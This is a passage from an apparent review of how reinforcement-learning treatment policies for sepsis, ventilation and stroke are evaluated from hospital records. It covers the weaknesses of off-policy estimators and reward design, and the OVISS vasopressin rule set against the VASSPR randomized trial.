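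Jeter and colleagues also describe how this kind of evaluation favours policies that differ from doctors' decisions in difficult cases. Some patients die despite the best available care. Their deaths lower the doctors' score but barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated them differently, because the evaluation gives those cases weights close to zero. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same argument about withholding treatment from critically ill patients, and avoids off-policy evaluation.

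### Predicting what nobody tried

For a *model-based* estimate, researchers use patient records to model how patients move between states under each treatment, then calculate the new policy's return in that model. This does not require recorded patients who followed the policy throughout, but the policy may have seemed the best choice only because of errors in the model.

To check whether such a value is believable, Gottesman and colleagues use the calculation that put the doctors' policy at about 30 in the first section. In general form, with a mortality of *m* and an average of T steps, it is

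V ≈ γᵀ × [100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m]

At their settings, a policy with zero mortality would score only about 50. Their model-based estimate was 70, which would also require much shorter stays. They gave the required length as under six steps, but the formula gives about seven. They built the model from the same training data as the policy, so overestimating a treatment's benefit could make the policy more likely to choose it and also raise the policy's score.

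Newer simulators still depend on the patient records used to build them. *MedGym* (Wang et al.) scores sepsis policies on simulated patients. It trains a separate neural network on each real patient's record and combines it with simple equations for the body's response. If a patient never received a vasopressor, the simulated response to one must come mostly from those equations.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* predicts returns directly, without simulating the patient. It repeatedly adjusts a function Q so that, at each recorded step, Q(s, a) moves closer to

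r + γ × Σ π_e(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next treatments a′. The learning rule in the first section takes the highest value among these treatments, whereas this one averages their values, weighted by how likely the new policy is to choose each treatment. The policy's value is then the prediction at the start of each patient's record, averaged across patients. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026), AI researchers have come to favour this method because it had low errors in large simulation studies.

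This method is unreliable where the records contain no data, because Q must extrapolate. Suppose again that the 100 invented patients include no untreated severe cases. The records then show 10% mortality in untreated mild patients and 50% in treated severe patients. If Q attributes the whole difference to the treatment, it predicts that 10% of untreated severe patients would die. If it attributes the difference to the illness, it predicts 50%. The estimated mortality for never treating is then 10% or 30%, but the true figure is 50%. The method also produces no weights that researchers could check for warning signs.

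*Doubly robust* estimation begins with the model's predictions and corrects them with recorded outcomes:

V_DR(s) = V̂(s) + ρ × [r + γV_DR(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and ρ is the importance-sampling ratio for one step. The term in brackets measures how far the patient's recorded course departed from the prediction for the treatment the patient received. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are correct.

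In the invented example, suppose the model predicts 50% mortality for untreated severe patients, so its estimate for never treating is 30%. If the records contain one of these patients, who dies, the correction adds

50 × (100% − 50%) / 100 = 25 percentage points

and raises the estimate to 55%. If the records contain none, there is nothing to correct the model and the estimate stays at 30%, about the same as the doctors' mortality.

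In Gottesman and colleagues' experiments, a weighted doubly robust estimator varied less than importance sampling and gave the learned policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. But the estimator relied on a model that overestimated the learned policy's value, and some of that bias carried over into its results. When the researchers used the weighted estimator without a model, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

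### Simple policies that outscore doctors

One way to test an estimator is to give it policies that no doctor would follow. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, did this with sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They compared ten policies: four trained by reinforcement learning, one that imitated doctors, and five that ignored the patient's condition. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering every combination of policy, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds.

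The table gives results for a reward of +100 if the patient survives the hospital stay and −100 if the patient dies. The doctors' actual average return was 61.54. CQL and DQN are reinforcement-learning methods.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 84.29 | −0.95 |
| No drugs or maximum doses, by coin toss at each step | 84.29 | −0.66 |
| Random choice among 25 dose combinations | 86.80 | −0.58 |
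| Maximum doses of both drugs | −89.05 | −0.38 |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | −0.54 |
| CQL | 89.37 | −0.51 |
| DQN | 87.62 | −0.35 |

Under weighted importance sampling, a policy that chooses between no treatment and the maximum dose by coin toss scores far higher than the doctors' care. CQL and DQN score only a few points higher than the coin toss, so beating the doctors on this measure is weak evidence that a policy is better than their care.

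The repeated value of 84.29 suggests where the scores come from. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and a patient who survives a record of 18 steps earns

100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29

The estimate for giving no drugs probably depends on one survivor, or on a few with equally long records. Two of the four learned policies received exactly the same value.

The doubly robust estimates have a different fault, which is that they imply implausibly high mortality. A value just below zero would mean that slightly more than half of the patients die, while the doctors' return of 61.54 implies a mortality of roughly 15%. The policy of giving every patient the maximum doses also ranked last of ten under weighted importance sampling but second under the doubly robust method. Luo and colleagues attribute such results to errors in both the method's value predictions and the importance weights used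 to correct them. They also based the value predictions on the treatments that doctors gave next instead of those the tested policy would have chosen, which left larger errors to correct.

The estimates varied just as widely between groups of patients. Under weighted importance sampling, choosing treatments at random scored 88.59 for one group of improving patients and −94.09 for another. The doctors' returns in those groups were 78.97 and 67.49, so the patients' real outcomes differed much less than the estimates did.

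Part of the instability comes from estimating how likely doctors were to give each treatment. Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors made its largest errors where it predicted small probabilities. Those probabilities are the denominators of the weights, so the patients with the least reliable weights tend to count most. Luo and colleagues tried adjusting the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies better, as other researchers had recommended, but the largest weights grew and some of the simple policies still outscored doctors.

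### Deaths and distance from the recommended dose

Some researchers have avoided these estimators by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero. This pattern does not by itself show that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew these plots for a learned policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy. All three produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

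Under a policy of never treating, the recommended dose is always zero, so a patient's distance from it is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality increases with distance even if the drugs do no harm.

The random policy gives a similar curve because researchers usually set the dose levels so that each one above zero covers a quarter of the doses doctors gave, and a few of those doses are very large. In Luo and colleagues' data, the median dose in the top vasopressor level is three times that of the level below it and about 20 times that of the lowest. On a plot scaled to fit the largest doses, any recommendation below the top level is close to zero, so for most patients the distance is again roughly the dose they received.

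The AI Clinician's developers published curves of this kind for two sets of hospital records. Jeter and colleagues point out that the results are inconsistent. Giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in MIMIC-III, but with no visible difference in the other records. The curves also do not adjust for how ill patients were initially or how soon they received antibiotics.

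Researchers still compare policies by how closely doctors' decisions agree with them. Tan and colleagues trained each of their sepsis policies on a different reward and argue that standard off-policy evaluation, which measures value under one fixed reward, cannot compare such policies fairly. They instead use regression to relate outcomes, such as the time until shock resolves, to how far doctors departed from each policy. This avoids choosing one reward for the comparison, but it has the same problem as the VentPilot study. Doctors may depart from a policy more often when a patient is sicker in ways the records do not capture.

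### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) reports that about 72% of patients in the standard sepsis data lacked a complete treatment record for the study period, mostly because they left intensive care early. Patients who leave early are usually recovering, so an analysis that ignores why they left can misjudge a policy. Their short records are also the most likely to keep a weight above zero in importance sampling.

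Spear and colleagues tested whether weighting removes the differences in severity between patients who received different treatments. If it does, the weighted groups should have similar measurements. Statisticians who study cause and effect routinely check this *covariate balance*, but AI researchers seldom do. Using the usual 25 dose combinations and up to 18 steps, Spear and colleagues could not show that the groups were balanced. At later steps, some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

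Researchers usually control such numbers by capping the weights or dividing by their total. In this test, both methods made the balance falsely appear to improve over time. After enough steps, every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all the weights are equal and the weighted comparison becomes identical to the unweighted one. Spear and colleagues conclude that either these studies have a high risk of bias or the existing balance checks do not work for long courses of treatment.

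A policy can have the same problem even if it closely imitates doctors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes doses that doctors might give and a separate program picks the one with the highest estimated value. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Without discounting, that would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, although Pei and colleagues caution that their values do not measure changes in mortality.

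The test group had 500 patients, but its effective sample size was 1.9 by the formula given earlier. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight. At 47% of steps, the ratio between the new policy's probability and the doctors' was so extreme that the researchers had to limit it to 20 or 1/20. A simple neural network trained only to copy the doctors did little better, with an effective sample size of 2.46. Pei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which the effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

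Small differences compound over many steps. If an imitation policy is 20% more likely than the doctors' estimated policy to choose each of one patient's 13 treatments, that patient's weight is about 11. If it is 20% less likely to choose each of another patient's 13 treatments, that patient's weight is about 0.055. The first patient then counts almost 200 times as much as the second.

The new system also scored better under fitted Q-evaluation, but this is weak confirmation because the doubly robust estimate started from the same predictions. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because Pei and colleagues calculated it by resampling patients without retraining the models, which leaves out the uncertainty in the predictions.

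The researchers took more care with data from a second hospital, where the system chose only vasopressor doses. They blended each policy with the doctors' estimated choices until, in a validation group, the effective sample size was at least 10% of the patients and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. The estimated advantage over doctors was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. The change of hospital may explain part of the difference, but blending also moves any policy's results closer to the doctors' results. If a policy is similar enough to current practice to be evaluated from patient records, its benefit may be too small to detect in them.

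## Can offline evaluation reveal a wrong reward?

Even a perfect off-policy estimate would not reveal a wrong reward, because it measures a policy only by the reward the designer chose. If researchers train a policy on a wrong reward and then score it with the same reward, a high score shows only that the training worked.

Suppose researchers compare two hypothetical vasopressor policies for septic shock over ten steps and know the exact outcomes of each. One reward gives a point for every step with blood pressure at 65 mmHg or above. Another gives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

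| Policy | Steps at target | Survivors per 100 patients | Return, pressure reward | Return, survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate doses | 7 | 80 | 7 | 60 |
| High doses | 9.5 | 72 | 9.5 | 44 |

A program trained on the pressure reward would learn to give high doses, and an evaluation using the same reward would rate them highly. More patients or a better estimator would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. The eight extra deaths appear only when someone scores the policies on survival.

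### Scoring under other reward weights

Roggeveen and colleagues scored policies under rewards not used to train them. They used 70% of 1,118 admissions of ventilated COVID-19 patients for training and the other 30% for testing. The admissions came from a Dutch database covering 25 intensive care units and lasted 12.8 days on average. The program chose PEEP and FiO2 every hour.

The intermediate reward depended mainly on changes in dead space (the share of each breath that takes no part in gas exchange) and the ratio of PaO2 to FiO2. The terminal reward combined death, length of stay in intensive care and where the patient went after leaving hospital. Nobody knew the right balance between the two rewards, so the researchers trained policies with six weightings (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8) and scored each policy under the five weightings it had not been trained on.

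They trained 69,120 models, varying the neural networks, training settings and reward weights. Each model produced two policies. One always chose the setting with the highest estimated value, and the other could change PEEP and FiO2 each by at most one level at a time. Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good in the first evaluation, but 7,547 of these (44%) did not do well under the other weightings. A study with a single reward could have selected any of those 7,547.

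Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the study has found a problem with the reward rather than a best policy.

Some of the 7,547 policies may have failed for another reason. With so many candidates and only about 335 admissions in the test set, some would score well by luck. Roggeveen and colleagues also mention overfitting as a possible cause.

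Passing under all six weightings does not guarantee that a policy improves both parts of the reward. Suppose the weight *w* multiplies the terminal reward, and let ΔI and ΔT be a policy's advantage over doctors on the intermediate and terminal parts. Its total advantage is

ΔI + w × ΔT

If ΔI is 10 and ΔT is −1, the total is 9.75 at the lowest weight and 2 at the highest. The policy therefore scores higher than doctors at every weight in the range, although its terminal outcomes are worse. Scoring each part separately would reveal the worse outcomes.

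An error in any part of the reward would also affect all six versions, because they weight the same parts differently. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to reward quality of life, but they had too little information about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead. A policy that shortened stays but left more survivors disabled would score better on that part under every weighting. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires each part of the reward to be desirable in itself.

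One model produced policies that scored in the top tenth and passed under every weighting, but it gave unusually low values to one setting, a PEEP of 10–14 with an FiO2 of 80–100%. The researchers found this bias by plotting the model's values for each setting and thought it could rule the model out for clinical use.

### When two versions of the same goal disagree

Changing the reward can also expose errors in the evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The learned policies chose among drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin. The reward depended mostly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). When the reward also included a penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors (p = 0.0002).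 One point of disability changes the reward by 0.167, so the apparent benefit was statistically significant but equal to only 6% of a point.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from their condition on arrival, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Rhee concludes that the first reward had contained information about how ill patients were at the start, and that this had made the policy look beneficial in the evaluation.

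In theory, subtracting the prediction should not affect a comparison between two policies. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so subtracting it changes the return by the same amount whichever policy treats the patient. With perfect training and evaluation, the advantage would have stayed the same, apart from the effect of two smaller terms, for death and near-complete recovery, that the second reward left out. The fall in the advantage is therefore stronger evidence of estimation errors than of a wrong goal.

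### Outcomes left out of the reward

A more direct test is to measure an outcome that was not used in training. Rhee looked at whether patients had another stroke, which these drugs are meant to prevent. Among 32,583 patients, no comparison between treatments showed a significant reduction in recurrent stroke. The analysis compared the drugs themselves, so it is indirect evidence about the learned policy.

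An outcome left out of the reward can reveal a harm only if the harm affects it. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, for example, deaths at 90 days revealed the harm from tight glucose control, but days in intensive care did not. The outcome must also be in the records, and most intensive-care databases don't record quality of life. It stops being an independent check if researchers use it to choose among policies. If they score thousands of policies on it and keep the best, they are in effect optimizing it too.

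Scoring a policy on a different outcome still requires an off-policy estimate, so small samples and confounding can distort this test as well.

### Looking at single patients

Doctors can also inspect what a policy would do for a particular patient, without using a score. Ji and colleagues, whose method picks out surprising cases, rebuilt the AI Clinician using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. In one patient state, where most measurements were normal, the doctors' most common choice over four hours was 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Only six patients in that state had received the policy's treatment, and all survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 13 died.

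The medical notes for one patient in this state described a woman recovering well from heart surgery. Her doctors were using drugs to remove excess fluid, so the recommended treatment would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. Missing data explain this error better than the reward does.

Another patient's notes raised doubts about the reward. He had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and he died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations under the learned policy, he survived for 90 days. Ji and colleagues point out that his doctors may have been aiming for comfort while he was in intensive care, whereas the policy was maximizing survival.

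The inspection also found a fault in the timing of the terminal reward. The records stop after 20 steps, and the method then adds the reward for 90-day survival or death as if the stay had ended there. A model trained on these records can learn that critically ill patients sometimes leave intensive care abruptly. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the cut-off and partly to recording only the highest dose in each four-hour step.

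*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes a wider conflict between the two kinds of evidence. Retrospective measures show lower mortality when doctors' care matches sepsis policies, but studies with clinicians suggest that the policies' recommendations are often spurious. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adding the doctors' treatments to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of changes in severity. If doctors treat similar patients too uniformly for the records to show the effect of a different dose, a better reward will not solve the problem.

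Expert reviews are hard to standardize and prone to confirmation bias, as Tang and Wiens (2023) note in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. Doctors are also unlikely to object to a policy that pursues a target they believe in.

### Testing the AI Clinician in dangerous situations

A review can be more systematic if experts define dangerous decisions in advance and count how often a policy makes them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The group, which included some of the system's developers, defined four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

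| Situation | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
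| Mean arterial pressure of at least 75 mmHg, over 10 L of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of at least 15 mmHg | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made at least one of these decisions 21,489 times and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. The system did better than doctors on three hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table could have been due to chance.

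Festor and colleagues then changed the reward by subtracting 30 points, a penalty they chose by trial and error, whenever a recorded decision met one of the definitions. The retrained system recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original system. The improvement may be small partly because a penalized decision can still have the highest expected total reward. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so without discounting, 30 points count as much as a 15-percentage-point change in the risk of death. Zhao warns against expressing strict clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because optimization can still favor a prohibited action when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

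The count of hazardous decisions for the retrained system is also weaker evidence than the count for the original. These definitions were an independent test of the original system because it had not trained on them. The researchers used them to retrain the system, then counted its hazardous decisions in the same training data.

The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors, but the 99.5 and the 90 were calculated with different rewards. Festor and colleagues conclude that the system became safer without a substantial loss of performance. They also explain that the estimate depends directly on the reward and that the new penalties would be expected to lower it. The fall therefore can't show whether more or fewer patients would survive. The estimates are also hard to believe. Without discounting, 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 died, and 0 would mean that half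 of the doctors' patients did. In the AI Clinician's original data, 22.5% of patients died.

The definitions can also misclassify reasonable care. In the first situation, doctors gave little or no treatment more than half the time, most often when patients were otherwise less ill. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data although the researchers tried to exclude them. The definitions also miss any danger that nobody thought to include. Festor and colleagues give the example of rapid fluids for a patient with heart failure, which their four definitions do not cover.

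### Asking doctors about treatments nobody gave

Tang and Wiens propose adding doctors' judgments to the records. For a patient who received one dose, a doctor estimates what would have happened with a different dose. Researchers call this estimate a *counterfactual annotation*.

Treating a doctor's judgment about an untried treatment as an extra patient gives wrong estimates of a policy's value. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and earn a reward of 1, and half are severely ill and earn 0, whatever the treatment. Every policy has a value of 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, both on drug A, and a doctor correctly judges that the mildly ill patient would also have earned 1 on drug B. If researchers add that judgment as a third patient, two-thirds of the patients appear to be mildly ill, and the estimated value of a new policy can rise to 0.67.

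Tang and Wiens instead divide each real patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the judgments, so that every patient still counts once. For a single decision, the patient contributes

Σ wₐ × [π_e(a|s) / π⁺(a|s)] × cₐ

The sum runs over all treatments *a*. Here cₐ is the recorded reward for the treatment the patient received and the doctor's estimate for any other. The weights wₐ add up to 1, and π⁺ is the behaviour policy adjusted for the added judgments. If doctors judge every untaken treatment and all the weights are equal, the formula simplifies to

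Σ π_e(a|s) × cₐ

which is the average outcome under the new policy's choices.

This can correct the estimated death rate for never treating in the previous section's example. The records may contain no untreated severe patients, but doctors may correctly judge that 90% of the 50 severe patients would have died without treatment. The estimate is then 5 deaths among mild patients plus 45 among severe ones, which gives the true death rate of 50%.

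When treatment involves a series of decisions, the doctor has to estimate the total return after the alternative dose, assuming that the new policy chooses all later treatments. Doctors would find it easier to imagine their usual care continuing, but that biases the estimate. Tang and Wiens tried both kinds of judgment in a sepsis simulator, and they also tried correcting the bias with a calculation from the records. They used 50 sets of 1,000 simulated patients, with rewards between −1 and 1.

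| Method | Typical error | Worse policies rated better than current care | Better policies rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | 0.113 | 34% | 16% |
| Perfect judgments added as extra patients | 0.128 | 12% | 78% |
| Perfect judgments, correctly weighted | 0.013 | 5% | 4% |
| Judgments that assume usual care | 0.070 | 22% | 8% |
| The same judgments, corrected | 0.028 | 4% | 14% |

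The simulator supplied all the judgments, so the results do not show how accurately doctors can make them. With 25 dose combinations at each of 14 steps, covering every alternative for 1,000 patients would take 336,000 judgments. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some of them and using a model to fill in the rest.

Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *CANDOR* that biased judgments can be worse than none. If the doctors in the example thought that only 60% of untreated severe patients would die, the estimate for never treating would fall to 35%. Mandyam and colleagues recommend a doubly robust method that uses the judgments only to train the prediction model and corrects its predictions with real outcomes. They prove that this method is right on average even with biased judgments, provided that researchers know the probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices and that doctors sometimes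 gave every treatment the new policy would choose. If the records contain one untreated severe patient, who dies, the correction raises the estimate from 35% to 55%. If they contain none, the estimate stays at 35%. The guarantee therefore does not apply when doctors never gave a treatment that the new policy would choose, which is when judgments would be most useful.

This method had the lowest error of those compared, and Tang and Wiens's original method had the highest, in a test on hospital records of potassium treatment with 100 judgments from a language model.

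Accurate judgments still do not test the reward. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, had language models predict a patient's potassium or sodium after a different dose, and found that in most cases the predictions improved off-policy estimates up to a point. A fixed formula turned each prediction into a reward. It gives 1 point within the normal range and, for a value *x* above the upper limit *b*,

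exp[−½ × ((x − b) / 2.5)²]

As printed, the formula uses the same constant, 2.5, for both substances. With upper limits of about 5 for potassium and 145 for sodium, a potassium of 7.5 and a sodium of 147.5 both earn 0.61 points, although that potassium level can stop the heart and that sodium level is barely abnormal. A model that predicted both levels perfectly would not correct this fault.

### Which faults each check can detect

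| Check | Wrong balance between parts of the reward | Error shared by all the rewards tried | Too little data about a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward only | No | No | Sometimes, from a low effective sample size |
| Other reward weights | Yes, if the range is wide enough | No | Sometimes, if the estimates disagree |
| Left-out outcome | Yes, if it affects that outcome | Yes, if the outcome does not share the error | No |
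| Inspection of single patients | If doctors recognize the harm | If doctors recognize the harm | Often, when the advice is unusual |
| Defined hazards | Only if it leads to a listed hazard | Only if it leads to a listed hazard | Only if it leads to a listed hazard |
| Judgments of untaken treatments | No | No | They can fill the gap if they are accurate |

Harms that neither designers nor doctors expect are the hardest to find. Of these checks, examining an outcome that the reward leaves out is the most likely to reveal such a harm, but confounding in past records can still hide it.

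## What happened when the advice was tested in patients?

A randomized trial can show whether patients would do better under a learned policy, but past records cannot. The large recent sepsis trials tested strategies similar to what learned policies recommend, such as giving a drug earlier, but not the policies themselves. Learned systems have guided insulin doses for real patients, though in small studies that measured glucose.

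### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors add it when norepinephrine alone does not keep a patient's blood pressure up, but guidelines do not define the norepinephrine dose at which to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to choose when to start it, using records of 3,608 patients already receiving norepinephrine at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the program decided whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then evaluated the learned rule on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals.

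In the records from the other hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients, compared with 87% who would have received it under the rule. The median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin was started was 0.37 µg/kg/min in practice and 0.20 under the rule. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, and about 6,500 others would have received it under the rule but never did. Of those 2,362 patients, only 14% started in the hour that the rule recommended.

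### What the reward counted

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about critical-care research, lists the points that made up the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour the patient survives | +1 |
| Death | −20, in the last hour of the record |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg rises to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
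| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The review calls these values seemingly arbitrary. It points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours receives the same total reward as one who dies there after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who died receives a slightly higher total.

A quick recovery can lose even more points. The hourly points stop when the record ends, which happens once the patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. If nothing is added for the time afterwards, a patient who recovers and leaves the record at hour 30 earns 30 survival points, while a patient who is still in shock at hour 120 and later dies in hospital earns 100. This reward therefore favors long records, unlike the negative glucose rewards, which favored short runs.

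Another weakness is that vasopressin allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, which earns a point whether or not the patient is recovering. Vasopressin can also lower the SOFA score, because the score rises with the norepinephrine dose but has no points for vasopressin. For example, if a patient starts vasopressin and her norepinephrine falls from 0.12 to 0.08 µg/kg/min, her cardiovascular score drops from 4 to 3, although she now needs two drugs instead of one.

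The formula can also count that drop several times. If it compares each hour with the hour six hours later, a single lasting fall in SOFA adds 3 points in each of six consecutive hours, or 18 in total. The fall in norepinephrine adds another 4 in the same way, bringing the total to 22, more than the 20 subtracted for a death. Some of these points go to hours before the drug was started, so the program may attribute an effect of treatment to waiting. This arithmetic does not show that the program learned to exploit the formula.

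When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component of the reward the same weight, the results were no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour time steps.

### How strong was the link with survival?

The rule earned an estimated 31 more points per patient than the doctors did (weighted importance sampling, 95% confidence interval 15 to 52). This difference can't be converted into lives saved, because a patient can gain 31 points by staying in the record for 31 more hours.

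The researchers therefore also compared deaths directly. For each hour, they recorded whether the doctors' decision matched the rule, and they weighted the patients to adjust for measured differences in illness. Care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (deaths divided by survivors), with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients at the other hospitals died. If the ratio applied to that figure, mortality would fall to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

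The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be with a measure called the *E-value*:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)), where R = 1/√0.81 ≈ 1.11

The square root converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio. The formula gives 1.46, so a factor that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of survival by about 46% could explain the whole association. The formula gives 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, so a factor that raised both chances by about 27% would be enough to leave the result uncertain.

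Some of the study's other checks were less favourable than the main result. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. Adding hospital and intensive-care-unit characteristics in the largest dataset gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). Kalimouttou and colleagues describe that result as consistent with the main one. It points in the same direction, but it is also compatible with no benefit.

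The link with kidney treatment was much stronger. Patients whose care matched the advice had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomized trials of vasopressin had found no significant mortality benefit and little improvement in kidney function. Such a large association is hard to reconcile with those trials unless timing matters enormously or healthier patients were more likely to receive care that matched the advice.

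Patients can also do better when their care matches a different rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when care departed from the protocol.

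Both rules may be good, but patients whose illness takes a predictable course may also be easier to treat by any protocol and more likely to survive. De Nadal warns that hidden differences between patients and bias from the timing of treatment could account for the association.

### A randomized trial of earlier vasopressin

Some doctors took OVISS as evidence for giving vasopressin earlier. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but she concluded that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". A randomized trial has since tested that conclusion.

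*Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in the PRECIS-2 database, which rates how closely trials resemble everyday care, describes a comparison of two thresholds for adding vasopressin to other vasopressors. Under the early strategy, the hospital recommended vasopressin when the combined dose of the other drugs reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Under the late strategy, the threshold was 0.4 µg/kg/min. Each hospital started with a randomly assigned strategy and switched every month, which *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) calls a cluster-crossover design. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

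Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults at 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025. Survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or any other outcome. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

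VASSPR tested earlier treatment for everyone, not the OVISS rule. The two overlap only in part:

| Strategy | Norepinephrine dose when vasopressin starts (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|
| VASSPR, early | 0.1 or more |
| OVISS rule | Median 0.20, middle half of patients 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Protocol studied by de Nadal | 0.25 or more |
| Doctors in the OVISS records | Median 0.37, middle half of patients 0.17 to 0.69 |
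| VASSPR, late | 0.4 or more |

The invented patient from the first section, whose norepinephrine dose peaked at 0.22, would have qualified for vasopressin at hour 4 under the early strategy and never under the late one. The OVISS rule relies mainly on the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. In a quarter of the patients it would treat, it starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose below 0.08, earlier than even the early strategy, and in another quarter it waits until the dose is above 0.45, past the late threshold.

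The trial is therefore stronger evidence against Achamallah's general conclusion than against the rule. In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their method by examining a policy of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began. Consistent with the trial, this policy was not linked to lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

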